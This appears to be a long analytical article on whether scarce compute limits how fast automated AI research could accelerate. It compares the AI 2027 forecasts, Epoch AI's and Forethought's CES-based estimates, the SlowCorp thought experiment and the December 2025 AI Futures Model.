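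| Speed with a tenth of the compute | Weight on compute (α) | Ceiling when σ is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.59 | 3.4 |
| 40% | 0.29 | 19 |
| 60% | 0.15 | 90 |

If the 40% figure in AI 2027 is right, a σ of 0.7 lowers its forecast for the superhuman AI researcher only moderately. AI 2027 assumes that each tenfold cut in compute has the same proportional effect, which amounts to a σ of 1. Before adjusting for the workers' skill and sameness, it arrives at a speedup of 21, which a σ of 0.7 would reduce to 14. The gap widens as labor increases further, because the speedup cannot exceed 19 with a σ of 0.7.

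On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil argued that such polls make compute look less important than it is. A researcher may be able to imagine having 30 times less compute, but would still learn from everyone who kept theirs. Both sides rely on an estimate of how fast a whole company or industry would progress after such a cut, which nobody has measured. If it would progress at 20% of its current speed, the ceiling on the speedup is below 4.

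### Why progress would slow down again

A ceiling on the pace would still allow fast progress for a long time if good ideas were equally easy to find throughout. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a standard formula for how they get harder to find:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

Here A is software efficiency, E is research effort, and θ is a constant. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. The returns to research, r, equal λ/β. If AI does all the research and labor is the only input, progress accelerates whenever r is above 1.

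Epoch AI's best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure the effect of each change. The estimate of r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be above or below 1. For computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, the median estimates were above 1, but each relied on a single figure for the average rate of progress. Epoch AI warned that the formula exaggerates the case for an explosion if experiments matter too. The Stockfish estimate can't separate research effort from experiments, because it measures effort by the number of tests the developers ran.

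The CES function's output, Y, can serve as the research effort in this formula. With fixed compute, progress accelerates only while r × s is above 1, where s is the percentage by which 1% more labor raises Y. With equal weights and a σ of 0.7, s starts at 0.5 and falls as labor grows. If r is 2 or less, progress never accelerates. If r is 3, progress stops accelerating once labor reaches 5 times its starting level. If r is 4, which is about the value that Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures imply, the acceleration stops at 13 times.

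These results are close to Epoch AI's claim that, with a σ of 0.7, a software intelligence explosion would fizzle out after "less than an order of magnitude" of improvement. Erdil and Barnett did not show how they got this figure, and Forethought could only guess at their method.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that r is higher than Epoch AI thinks and will probably stay well above 1. Researchers usually estimate r by asking how much less compute a new method needs to match an old result. Kokotajlo and Lifland would also ask how much more compute an old method would need to match a new one, and possibly no amount would be enough. In their example, the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years and never play as well as the best chess programs. If better algorithms bring abilities that older ones could never reach, the usual estimates of r are too low.

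This is a reasonable objection to the claim that ideas quickly get harder to find, but it does not address complementarity. In the example above, a higher r delays the slowdown but does not prevent it. Once labor has grown 900-fold, s is only about 0.05, and r would have to be above 19 for progress to keep accelerating.

### GATE and the limits of software

Epoch AI published a larger economic model, *GATE* (2025), which simulates how AI could automate the world economy. Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed with two of its assumptions.

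First, the speed of software research in GATE depends on how much money people invest in it, so better AI speeds up research only if investment rises. Extra money also has a small effect. With the value derived in GATE's appendix, ten times as much investment makes software improve about 1.4 times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland prefer a model in which more efficient software directly provides more research labor. Epoch AI chose its approach for simplicity, to avoid tracking human and AI labor separately. GATE therefore leaves out the feedback loop at the center of this dispute, so its slower takeoff is not evidence that the loop would fail.

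GATE also assumes that software can become at most 10,000 times as efficient as at the start of 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland call this limit "far too low" and point to an earlier model by Davidson, which allowed a factor of a trillion. The limit slows progress long before software reaches it. In GATE, a 100-fold improvement halves the growth rate, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. With a trillion-fold limit, the same improvement would cut the growth rate by only a sixth.

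Epoch AI calls its figure "highly speculative" and allows anything from 50 to 100 million. It considered three rough arguments:

- A theoretical minimum for the compute needed to classify images suggests that a leading system could have used about 10 billion times less.
- A comparison with the human brain suggests room for a factor of about a trillion.
- Algorithms improved by a factor of about 10,000 in the decade after 2014, and another factor of 10,000 seems more likely than not.

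The default of 10,000 matches the most cautious of the three, so the criticism has some force.

Epoch AI's argument is about how far software can improve, whereas complementarity is about how fast it can improve on fixed hardware. At the recent pace of 3- to 4-fold improvement a year, a 10,000-fold improvement would take about seven or eight years. A company with a multiplier of 250 would achieve it in about 11 days, so if Epoch AI's limit is right, AI 2027's higher multipliers could last only briefly. Even if the limit is wrong, scarce compute could still keep the company from reaching those multipliers.

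Kokotajlo and Lifland also considered the objection that the multiplier must level off somewhere, perhaps below 1,000. They agreed that it must, said they were very unsure where, and noted that their scenario would be much the same if it stopped at 1,000. But their answer doesn't rule out a ceiling of 5 or even 90, which would change the scenario a great deal.

### What the calculation leaves out

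The manufacturing estimates come from ordinary differences between factories. Forethought notes that labor per unit of capital in such studies often varies only by a factor of about two. AI 2027 requires a factor of hundreds, and nobody has tested the CES function over such a range.

The formula also counts chips, but researchers need experiments. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel pointed out that better software reduces the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, so the same chips can run more experiments. The critics can answer with Erdil's claim that many innovations work only at large scale. If so, researchers need near-frontier experiments, each a large fraction of the size of the biggest training runs of the day, and running more small tests would help them less.

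The most important omission is that AI workers may be smarter as well as more numerous. Manufacturing data can show what happens when a factory hires more people, but not what happens when everyone becomes a better scientist than anyone alive. If a smarter researcher is simply worth several ordinary ones, then L goes up and the ceiling stays where it is. But a smarter researcher may also learn more from each experiment. In the formula, this multiplies the value of compute by a factor T, for research taste:

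Y = [α(T × K)^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The ceiling becomes T × α^(1/ρ), where T is how many times as much researchers learn from each experiment. With equal weights and a σ of 0.7, researchers who learn ten times as much could make progress up to 50 times faster on the same chips. They would need to learn about 50 times as much to reach a multiplier of 250, and about 400 times as much to reach 2,000.

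Kokotajlo and Lifland's strongest reply to the critics is therefore their example against Amdahl's law, an AI that is good only at choosing experiments. Such an AI raises T, so it can speed up research even if σ is low and the company gets no more chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that experiments need compute, but they deny that a fixed supply of compute limits how much researchers can learn. Economists' estimates of σ can't show how high T could go.

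## The reply that compute limits bind late

Tom Davidson agrees with the critics that AI research needs experiments and that the speedup may have a ceiling. But in the Forethought note that put their argument into the CES formula, he argues that the ceiling is probably far above today's pace, so an AI company could greatly speed up its research on fixed hardware before scarce compute held it back.

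The dispute is over ρ, which describes how easily labor replaces compute. The further ρ falls below 0, the lower the ceiling on research speedups. Davidson understood that economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights on labor and compute, these values give ceilings from about 2 to 100. Epoch AI's σ of 0.7, which he converts to a ρ of roughly −0.4, gives a ceiling of almost 6. He thinks ρ for AI research is higher than nearly all of these estimates.

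### Why labor may replace compute more easily in AI research

Some of Davidson's reasons only cast doubt on the estimates. Economists find ρ hard to measure, and their data cover only small changes in the ratio of labor to capital.

Estimates of ρ also depend on the length of time studied. Most studies measure how output changes within a year or so when a business adds workers but not machines. Over longer periods, economists find values of ρ closer to 0, and the Cobb-Douglas function, which has a ρ of exactly 0, describes long-run growth well. Davidson, borrowing from the economist Charles Jones, explains that a business at first lacks the machines to make good use of extra workers but later invents production methods that suit its new mix of workers and machines. An AI company with millions of new AI researchers could likewise reorganize its research around them. Davidson suggests this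 could take days or weeks instead of years because the AIs think so fast.

That conclusion may be premature, because the company would also need compute to test which shortcuts still give reliable results.

Davidson expects a higher ρ partly because AI workers would be smarter and faster as well as more numerous. He cites the AI 2027 survey on the quality of researchers, but that survey is at least as good evidence for a higher T, the factor for research taste, and a higher T raises the ceiling whatever ρ is.

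Like Patel, he points out that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. After a hundredfold improvement, a one-day test that used to need 1,000 chips would need ten. A company that improves its software would therefore get both more labor and more experiments from the same hardware.

Davidson also estimates ρ from the ceiling it implies, meaning how much faster algorithms would improve if today's AI companies added trillions of superintelligent researchers. A ceiling below 10 times seems implausible to him, which rules out any ρ below −0.3. A ceiling below about 30 times also seems somewhat implausible, so he puts ρ above −0.2. He bases these judgements on conversations with AI researchers about what abundant labor could do, such as shrinking experiments, stopping them early and optimizing every part of the software. He notes that a washing machine factory has much less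 to gain from this kind of work.

Davidson's range depends most on this argument, which relies on intuition about the number in dispute. Kokotajlo and Lifland got a speedup of 417 from a similar list of gains and set it aside as too high. Davidson acknowledges that a skeptic could accept a low ceiling.

The reason Davidson ranks highest is that AI research can take several routes. In the CES formula, progress depends on the scarcer input, but he thinks a company could choose among these routes and needs only one to work. It might learn from small experiments, design much better experiments, build scaffolding around existing models, or use its models to produce training data for their successors.

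Some of these routes need more compute than they seem to. In Dean's forecast, generating training data takes 20 to 27% of the leading company's chips, a larger share than experiments take until late 2027. Low-compute routes, such as scaffolding, may run out of improvements early. The argument works only if at least one low-compute route can produce a lot of progress.

### What his range allows

Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which corresponds to a σ between 0.83 and 1. This table shows how fast progress would go with today's compute and equal weights:

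| Labor compared with today | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 900 times | 4.8 | 10 | 17 | 30 |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 20 | 66 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 | No ceiling |

Forethought describes the differences within this range as minor until labor has grown by a factor of about 100,000, but they matter sooner for AI 2027. The workforce of its superhuman AI researcher provides 900 times the labor, which could make progress anywhere from 10 to 30 times faster before counting the workers' greater skill. The later milestones need an even higher ρ, above −0.13 for a ceiling of 250 and above −0.09 for a ceiling of 2,000. In the lower part of Davidson's range, AI 2027's last two multipliers are out of reach unless better research taste raises the ceiling.

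Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40%, even with compute bottlenecks. He defines one as an increase in effective training compute of at least 100,000 times in less than a year, without more hardware. Effective compute expresses a software improvement as the amount of extra compute that would have had the same effect. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from Redwood Research, forecasts faster growth, with a median increase of about a million-fold in the first year.

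At the recent rate of improvement, three- to fourfold a year, a gain of 100,000 times would take eight to ten years. To fit that gain into one year, Davidson's explosion needs an average multiplier of about ten, which a ceiling of 32 would allow. AI 2027 forecasts much faster progress. In its median estimates, humans would take 118 years to get from superhuman coder to artificial superintelligence, and it forecasts that this will happen in about 13 months. Even if Davidson is right that compute limits bind late, they could still bind too early for AI 2027's forecast.

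### Whether only large experiments count

Davidson's point about getting more experiments from each chip has an obvious weakness, which he raises himself. Perhaps only near-frontier experiments teach researchers what they need to know. He suggests counting as near-frontier any experiment that uses 1% as much compute as the largest training run. A company could then run at most

E = 100 × total compute / compute for the largest training run

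In Dean's forecast for 2026, training takes 40% of the company's compute and experiments take 6%. If all of the training compute went into one run, each near-frontier experiment would use 0.4% of the company's total compute, and the company could run 15 of them a year.

Better algorithms would not raise this number. The company would use them to train a more capable model on the same chips, and 1% of that training run would take as much compute as before. The number of useful experiments could stay at 15 even if labor grew a thousandfold.

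Davidson answers that researchers may be able to learn what they need from ever smaller experiments. He also notes that over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run significantly fewer near-frontier experiments. If these experiments were the bottleneck, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not.

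The historical answer is weaker than it looks, because research labor was growing at the same time. Davidson guesses that it grew about tenfold over the decade, after allowing for lower average quality and duplicated work. In the CES formula with a ρ of −0.4, ten times the labor and half the experiments still give about 1.5 times as much research effort. So the growth in labor could have made up for the drop in experiments, even if the ceiling is low. Davidson also later guessed that the number of experiments at individual companies had fallen only a little, or perhaps not at all. The decade is therefore weak evidence about what happens when labor grows by a factor of 900.

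Whether small experiments are good enough depends on how well their results carry over to large models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that some advances, including the transformer, pay off mainly at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats such advances as a possible argument for or against a software intelligence explosion, depending on the rest of the model. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* quotes the AI researcher Sholto Douglas as saying that changes that help at small scales can hurt at larger ones. Companies therefore have to keep doing big runs to check whether their research is still on track.

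Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, suggested a way around the problem in the same discussion. An automated company could aim for a final training run of about 10^25 arithmetic operations instead of one roughly 1,000 times larger, which would leave it enough compute to run many experiments close to that size. He estimated that it would give up a little over four years' worth of algorithmic progress. At 20 times the normal pace, it would recover that in about two and a half months.

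Davidson called this a plausible strategy, but he doubted that small models can teach researchers everything. He asked whether anyone could have developed tool use or reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, which may not be smart enough to learn these skills. A company that lowers its frontier has to choose a model size large enough for the next important idea to work, and it may not know that size in advance.

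### A lone researcher with today's chips

Greenblatt also objected to the CES argument itself, because its result depends on the starting point. He imagined a world with today's compute in which only one person, Bob, works on AI. Bob is as good as the median employee of an AI company but thinks ten times more slowly. If Bob used the formula with a ρ of −0.4 and equal weights, he would conclude that even billions of superintelligent colleagues would speed up progress less than sixfold, yet real AI companies obviously make progress far more than six times faster than Bob would.

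The same reasoning works in the other direction. Researchers whose only computer was a man with an abacus could use the formula to show that modern chips would hardly help them.

Davidson replied that equal weights suit today's companies but not Bob. AI companies pay top researchers very high salaries, and their researchers keep asking for more compute, so both inputs must still be valuable. Bob can't use all the chips he already has, so he would gain almost nothing from more chips but a lot from a colleague.

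The formula supports this reply. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, so that Bob provides a ten-thousandth of its labor. If labor and compute have equal weight for the company and ρ is −0.4, compute has a weight of only about 2.5% for Bob, and his ceiling is about 10,000 times his own pace. That is the same absolute pace as the company's ceiling, which is 5.7 times its own pace. Bob's mistake is to copy the company's weights. His example shows that equal weights need evidence, but it doesn't refute the formula.

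Greenblatt's historical version of the objection is stronger. He estimated that compute for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold since AlexNet, the 2012 image recognition system that set off the deep learning boom. Research labor, adjusted for quality and for the difficulty of working in parallel, had grown perhaps 100-fold. If the two inputs were strong complements, this uneven growth should have made one of them nearly worthless.

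If labor and compute have equal weight today and ρ is −0.4, the formula implies that doubling research labor in 2012 would have sped up progress by only about a quarter of a percent. If they had equal weight in 2012 instead, extra compute would be almost useless today. Neither result seems true. Strong complementarity also implies that companies should spend a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it gets cheaper, but Greenblatt pointed out that they don't.

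Davidson found this compelling and moved further toward a ρ above −0.2, at least for a formula that counts raw compute. But he thought the critics could avoid the objection by counting near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. The number of these experiments has changed little, so the ratio of labor to experiments has risen only about tenfold, and with a ρ of −0.4 both labor and experiments would still be valuable. This way of counting also explains why companies keep spending more on compute. The largest training runs keep growing, so a company needs more chips each year just to run the same number of near-frontier experiments.

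There is another kind of ceiling that survives Greenblatt's objection, and he described it himself. Suppose more compute always speeds up research, while labor multiplies the pace by a factor that eventually stops rising:

pace = f(K) × g(L), where g(L) has a maximum

A company with Bob as its only researcher would be far below the maximum of g, so real companies could be much faster than Bob. Compute could grow 100-million-fold and still be valuable, because f(K) has no maximum. But if today's companies were already at a tenth of g's maximum, unlimited labor could make them at most ten times faster. They might be that close to the maximum if researchers can improve an experiment's design only so far and always learn less from many small experiments than from a few large ones.

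Greenblatt thought this model somewhat plausible but disliked its implication that extra labor would eventually be worth nothing, even if labor and compute grew together. Davidson found that less strange, because the largest training runs grow along with compute, and an experiment a billionth of their size may reveal nothing useful. But he doubted that such limits would matter before research was ten times faster.

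Davidson considered one more limit, on how quickly a company can do experiments that depend on each other's results. He sketched it as

progress per week = log(1000 + √(L × E))

where L is labor and E is the number of near-frontier experiments. More labor helps at first, but the gains soon become tiny. To make progress ten times faster than log(1000), √(L × E) would have to reach about 10^30. He rejected this formula because it would mean that other sciences, too, gain almost nothing from growing past a certain size, which has never happened. It also requires a convenient constant, one that makes labor very useful up to the level of today's companies and nearly useless beyond it.

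### Slow corporations

Greenblatt and Lifland developed the question of starting points into a thought experiment in May 2025. They compared three imaginary AI companies that have the same total amount of compute but very different workforces:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
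| Quality of staff | All at the level of today's median | Like today's companies after rapid hiring | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp is a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI has taken over its research, with 200,000 AI researchers who each work 50 times faster than a human. These figures roughly match AI 2027's workforce of superhuman AI researchers. Because the researchers experience 50 years of work in each calendar year, they have only a fiftieth as much computing available per year of work.

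SlowCorp would get much less done in its week than NormalCorp would in its year. Greenblatt, who wrote most of the post, guessed that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of its year or less. He argued that moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should help at least as much as moving from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so AutomatedCorp should be at least 10 times faster than NormalCorp. His best guess was 20 times faster, close to AI 2027's multiplier of 25.

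He allowed for the fact that large teams duplicate each other's work. AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many people as NormalCorp, while SlowCorp has only five times fewer. Greenblatt and Lifland treat the two changes as equally important, which means that extra workers add much less in the larger company:

(4,000 / 800)^0.7 ≈ 3.1 and (200,000 / 4,000)^0.3 ≈ 3.2

The two steps may still differ in other ways. A week may be too short to get anything started, in which case SlowCorp would lose more than AutomatedCorp would gain. Losing a company's few best researchers may also hurt it more than raising everyone else to their level would help.

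The most serious problem is complementarity. Greenblatt and Lifland compare AI research to growing wheat, where having 100 times less water ruins the harvest but having 100 times more hardly improves it. Similarly, in the CES formula with equal weights and a σ of 0.7, a company with a fiftieth of the labor is 15 times slower, but a company with 50 times the labor is only 3.4 times faster. Someone who believes the speedup is capped at 5 times can therefore agree that SlowCorp would be hopeless and still expect little from AutomatedCorp.

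Greenblatt and Lifland reply that today's ratio of labor to compute has no special significance. Compute for research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, and companies can't buy faster employees at any price. They imagine aliens who have the same chips as humans but think 50 times more slowly. The aliens would be wrong to assume that faster workers would barely help them. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that humans have no more reason than the aliens to think they have reached the point where faster workers stop helping.

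The alien example has the same problem as the Bob example. The aliens would have more chips than they could use, while researchers at real companies say they are short of compute, which suggests that humans are closer than the aliens to the point where compute limits research. Davidson considered a similar alien company the strongest argument, though not a decisive one, against the near-frontier version of the CES model, because even very slow researchers could use extra compute, for example to search automatically through many designs.

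SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher and too little time to finish an ordinary training run. One commenter objected that it would fail mainly because today's research methods don't suit those conditions. If researchers had always been this scarce, the commenter argued, companies would have automated more of their experiments and learned to complete a training run in a day. SlowCorp would then be closer to NormalCorp, so we should expect a smaller speedup from AutomatedCorp. The commenter had no idea how much smaller, because such a world is too hard to imagine.

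Another commenter imagined SlowCorp with 200,000 chips and its working time spread over 50 years, in one four-hour session a year. This version has the same total labor and compute, but its experiments can run between sessions, and the commenter expected it to get a lot more done. If so, SlowCorp is weak partly because its chips have too little time to run experiments. Greenblatt and Lifland had asked readers to ignore such effects, but the commenter couldn't do so.

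A third commenter thought a speedup of 10 was more likely than 20, because 1,000 research groups working in parallel might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. Greenblatt answered that even under a harsh penalty for working in parallel, AutomatedCorp's 50-fold larger staff would be equivalent to a fivefold increase in speed, on top of each worker being 50 times faster. This addresses duplicated work but not how much the faster workers could do with the same chips.

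### A forecast of 2 to 32 times

Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated the speedup in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They assumed that AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times faster. They considered several estimates of how much faster software progress would go than in 2020 to 2024:

| Method | Speedup |
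|---|---|
| Forethought's interviews, direct answers | 10 |
| Forethought's interviews, separate gains multiplied together | 28 |
| AI 2027's calculation from polls about having less compute | 21 |
| Cobb-Douglas formula | 15 |

Only the last is independent of the evidence that AI 2027 used. It assumes a ρ of 0 and equal weights, so working 30 times faster speeds up progress by 30^0.5, or about 5.5. Having 30 times as many workers helps less because they get in each other's way. Davidson and Houlden put that gain at 30^0.3, or about 2.8. Multiplying the two gains gives a total speedup of about 15.

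Davidson and Houlden then chose a lower estimate for the speedup, with a median of 8 and a range from 2 to 32. They reasoned that weaker systems may already have made the easiest improvements by the time AI can do all the research. They gave equal probability to each doubling within the range, which leaves about a 9% chance of a speedup above 25.

The 8 and AI 2027's 25 are multipliers for different systems. Davidson and Houlden's AI workers are only as good as the people they replace, while a superhuman AI researcher matches the best human. Davidson and Houlden place their system closer in ability to the superhuman coder, for which AI 2027 forecasts a multiplier of 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied by 2.5 for the step up to the best researcher. The same adjustment would raise 8 to 20, or to about 10 with their discount for the sameness of AI workers. The two forecasts of the initial speedup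 are therefore fairly close.

AI 2027 and Forethought differ more about what happens after the initial jump. AI 2027's median has the multiplier rising from 25 to 250 in about four months. Forethought gives only about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at all. Davidson and Houlden use a version of r that counts only cognitive labor as the input. Progress accelerates when this r is above 1. Their estimate would be about 4 if compute kept growing. They lower it to 3 because the company can't run more experiments each year, and then to 1.7 because researchers no longer get larger clusters for discovering new kinds of algorithms. They then subtract 0.5 because improvements are likely to get harder to find by 2030, which leaves 1.2.

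In their simulations, AI makes more than three years of overall progress within one year about 60% of the time, and more than ten years of progress about 20% of the time. Because they attribute half of past progress to software, making three years of progress in one year requires software to average 6 times its recent pace, and making ten years of progress requires 20 times. They put the chance of an explosion faster than AI 2027's median scenario at roughly 20%.

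Even this more cautious forecast has no ceiling from compute, because the model sets ρ to 0, the top of the range Davidson had proposed in April. At a ρ of 0, 1% more labor always speeds up progress by 0.5%, but at a ρ of −0.2, the gain is only 0.2% once labor has grown 900-fold. The median return of 1.2 would then drop to about 0.5, and progress would start slowing down right after the initial jump. Progress would accelerate at that point only if ρ were above about −0.05.

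## The authors' revised model of December 2025

At the end of December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland replaced the AI 2027 forecasts with a single simulation, the AI Futures Model, which they built with Brendan Halstead and Alex Kastner. They had entered the research multipliers in AI 2027 by hand, but the new model calculates them with a chain of equations that takes experiment compute as one input.

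Davidson had included experiment compute in an earlier forecast, the Full Takeoff Model. The main difference is that AI Futures Project treats research taste as a separate skill and expects it to be the main driver of any software intelligence explosion, while Davidson and Houlden convert every improvement in AI into an equivalent number of extra workers.

The model has 33 parameters. The authors estimated some from data and describe the rest as "intuitive guesses". Each author chooses their own values, and a computer runs the model many times, drawing values from the ranges that author finds plausible. The results below use Lifland's values unless another author is named.

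### From coders to better software

The chain starts with coding labor, which combines human programmers and AI agents. As AI systems improve, they take over more of the coding tasks. Extra work on one task does little to make up for a shortage on another, so the tasks that AI can't yet do limit the total. The authors let the curve for the share of tasks automated level off at 105% instead of 100%, which guarantees that AI eventually does all of them. The company then has an Automated Coder, which means AI is good enough at coding that the company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for that work. An Automated Coder is slightly less capable than AI 2027's superhuman coder.

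Adding coders brings diminishing returns because people and agents working in parallel get in each other's way. The model raises coding labor to a power of about 0.5, so 100 times as many coders count as only about 10 times as much labor.

Coding labor and experiment compute together determine experiment throughput, the rate at which the company gets experiments done. The formula is the CES function from the critics' argument, with an exponent on each input:

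X = [α(C^0.65)^ρ + (1 − α)(L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

X is throughput, C is experiment compute, L is coding labor, and α is the weight on compute. X, C and L all equal 1 today. The exponent of 0.65 means that ten times as many chips count as about 4.5 times as many. The central value of ρ is about −0.155, which corresponds to a σ of 0.87, inside the range Davidson had proposed and well above Epoch AI's 0.7.

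Throughput says how many experiments the company runs but not how much it learns from them. The model multiplies throughput by research taste (T) to get research effort (R):

R = T × X

Research effort then improves software efficiency (S), by a version of the formula that Epoch AI used:

growth rate of S = θ × R × S^(−β)

As before, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Better software makes the AI workers better at coding and at choosing experiments, which raises L and T, and the chain repeats.

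### How far coding alone can go

If compute stays fixed and coding labor grows without limit, throughput approaches α^(1/ρ), as in the critics' version. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.155, this ceiling is about 87. It is very sensitive to the weights. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.63 lowers it to 20.

| Coding labor compared with today | Throughput with α = 0.5 | Throughput with α = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
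| 10 times | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 times | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 times | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 times | 13 | 6.0 |
| Unlimited | 87 | 20 |

For AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a company with a tenth of its compute would work at 40% of its normal speed. Both columns fit that assumption, with speeds of 45% if α is 0.5 and 37% if α is 0.63.

The model's 90% interval for the ceiling runs from 2 to 201, which includes both Epoch AI's 5 and Davidson's 32. If the uncertainty is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the middle of the interval is about 20, and there is roughly a one in six chance that the ceiling is 5 or lower. So the authors now accept that extra coders run into a ceiling, possibly one as low as the critics think.

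Even a high ceiling does not help much in practice, because working in parallel carries a penalty. In the more favorable column, a company with a million times as much coding labor would still run experiments only 13 times faster. AI Futures Project therefore expects further coding automation to matter "less and less" during a takeoff, as the company runs short of experiment compute. The two sides now largely agree on the value of adding more coding labor.

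### Why taste has no such ceiling

Research taste (T) multiplies the output of the CES function, so doubling T doubles research effort however many chips the company has and whether or not extra coders still help. The ceiling on research effort is again T × α^(1/ρ), which rises as long as taste improves. The only other limit in the model is an upper bound on how intelligent an AI can become.

This lets the model reach speedups as large as AI 2027's. The authors asked 12 people how much research taste varies between researchers, and Lifland's median estimate was that the best researchers get 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. (The survey for AI 2027 had given 3.25.) A superintelligent AI researcher is two such gaps above the best human and therefore three above the median:

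3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7 ≈ 51

If the company also had 10,000 times as much coding labor, research effort would be about 200 to 340 times that of a company of median researchers, depending on α. AI 2027's multiplier for this milestone was 250. The revised equations therefore still allow the old multipliers, and mainly change the estimate of how long a company would take to reach them.

But putting taste outside the CES function assumes that a shortage of experiments never limits the benefit of better judgement, which is part of what is in dispute. Someone who thinks a small experiment can reveal only so much, however well chosen, would put taste inside the function. Extra taste would then lose value as compute became scarcer, much as extra coding does. The surveys can't show which version is right, because they compare human researchers who have today's ratio of labor to compute.

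### The taste-only singularity

The authors ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own research through better taste alone, with no further gains from coding or compute. They call this a taste-only singularity. It happens if each doubling of the research speedup takes less time than the one before.

If taste (T) grows as a power of software efficiency (S), so that T = S^m, and throughput stays fixed, then under the model's equations the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m − β). Progress accelerates if m is larger than β, because taste then improves faster than ideas get harder to find. If m is smaller, progress slows down even though taste keeps improving.

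The ratio between the lengths of successive doublings, which the authors call b, is then

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

In AI 2027, b was about 0.7, so each doubling took roughly 70% as long as the last. In the new model's median case, b is 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last and there is no taste-only singularity. In the simplified equations, m is about twice β at AI 2027's value of b and about 80% of β at the new value.

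Ten doublings make research about 1,000 times faster. Together they take 3.2 times as long as the first doubling alone if b is 0.7, and 26 times as long if b is 1.2.

Lifland is very uncertain, and 38% of the simulations have a taste-only singularity. In 17% of them, b is at least as favorable as it was in AI 2027. Simulations with early automation also tend to have fast takeoffs, partly because the authors assumed that AIs that learn to code quickly also develop taste quickly. Of the simulations in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35% have a lower b than AI 2027 did.

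The authors estimated b from three quantities:

- how much more value the best researchers get from each experiment than the median researcher does
- how quickly an AI's taste improves as its effective compute grows
- how quickly ideas get harder to find

Most of the change since AI 2027 comes from the new estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. The gap between researchers doesn't explain the slower result, because AI 2027 had already estimated it explicitly. Neither does the rate at which ideas get harder to find, because the authors consider their new estimate of it fairly aggressive. To estimate how quickly taste improves, they looked at how quickly past AI systems had moved through the human range on various measures. This is better evidence than AI 2027 had, but using it assumes that taste improves in roughly the way other abilities did.

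### What the authors conceded

AI 2027 used a timelines model to forecast when the superhuman coder would arrive and a separate model for how fast progress would go afterwards. The timelines model had a serious gap because it treated labor as the only input to software progress, so AI assistance sped up progress without any need for more experiments. AI Futures Project estimates that including experiment compute as an input delays the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder by about a year.

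That is one part of a larger change. With median parameters, the timelines model had put the superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new model puts it in December 2031:

| Change to the model | Delay to the superhuman coder |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | About 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for growth in the length of tasks AI can do | About 1 year |
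| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | About 1 year |
| Experiment compute becomes an input | About 1 year |

The two-year item also includes an error relevant to the critics' argument. The timelines model implicitly assumed that ideas don't get harder to find. In the model, if AI doubled the pace of software research and then stopped improving, software efficiency would keep growing at twice the old rate forever. The authors wrote that they had not noticed this assumption. A bug and an optimistic choice of method also inflated the model's estimate of AI's early contribution to research.

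The one-year delay can't be used to estimate how much compute bottlenecks should lower the multipliers in the separate takeoff forecast, because those multipliers already included a judgement-based discount for scarce experiments.

### A slower and less extreme takeoff

The takeoff forecast changed too, mainly because of the new way of estimating b:

| | AI 2027 takeoff forecast | AI Futures Model |
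|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting from superhuman coder to superintelligence at least as fast as AI 2027's median | 50% | 38% |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last (b) | 0.7 | 1.2, from taste alone |
| Compute during the takeoff | Fixed | Growing |

The 38% in the first row is a separate measure from the chance of a taste-only singularity, which is also 38%. Some simulations reach superintelligence quickly without a taste-only singularity, because the company keeps adding chips and still gets a little help from coding automation.

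Growing compute also makes the new distribution less extreme. In AI 2027, a company whose feedback loop was too weak had the same chips and little way to make further progress, whereas in the new model it can wait for more chips. The authors report some simulations in which takeoff lasts only months and others in which superintelligence arrives only after compute has grown.

As a result, the headline takeoff forecast no longer shows what AI could do with a fixed supply of chips. The probability of a taste-only singularity is a closer measure because it excludes growth in compute. By that measure, self-sustaining acceleration on fixed hardware was somewhat less likely than not in Lifland's model, whereas AI 2027's median case had assumed it.

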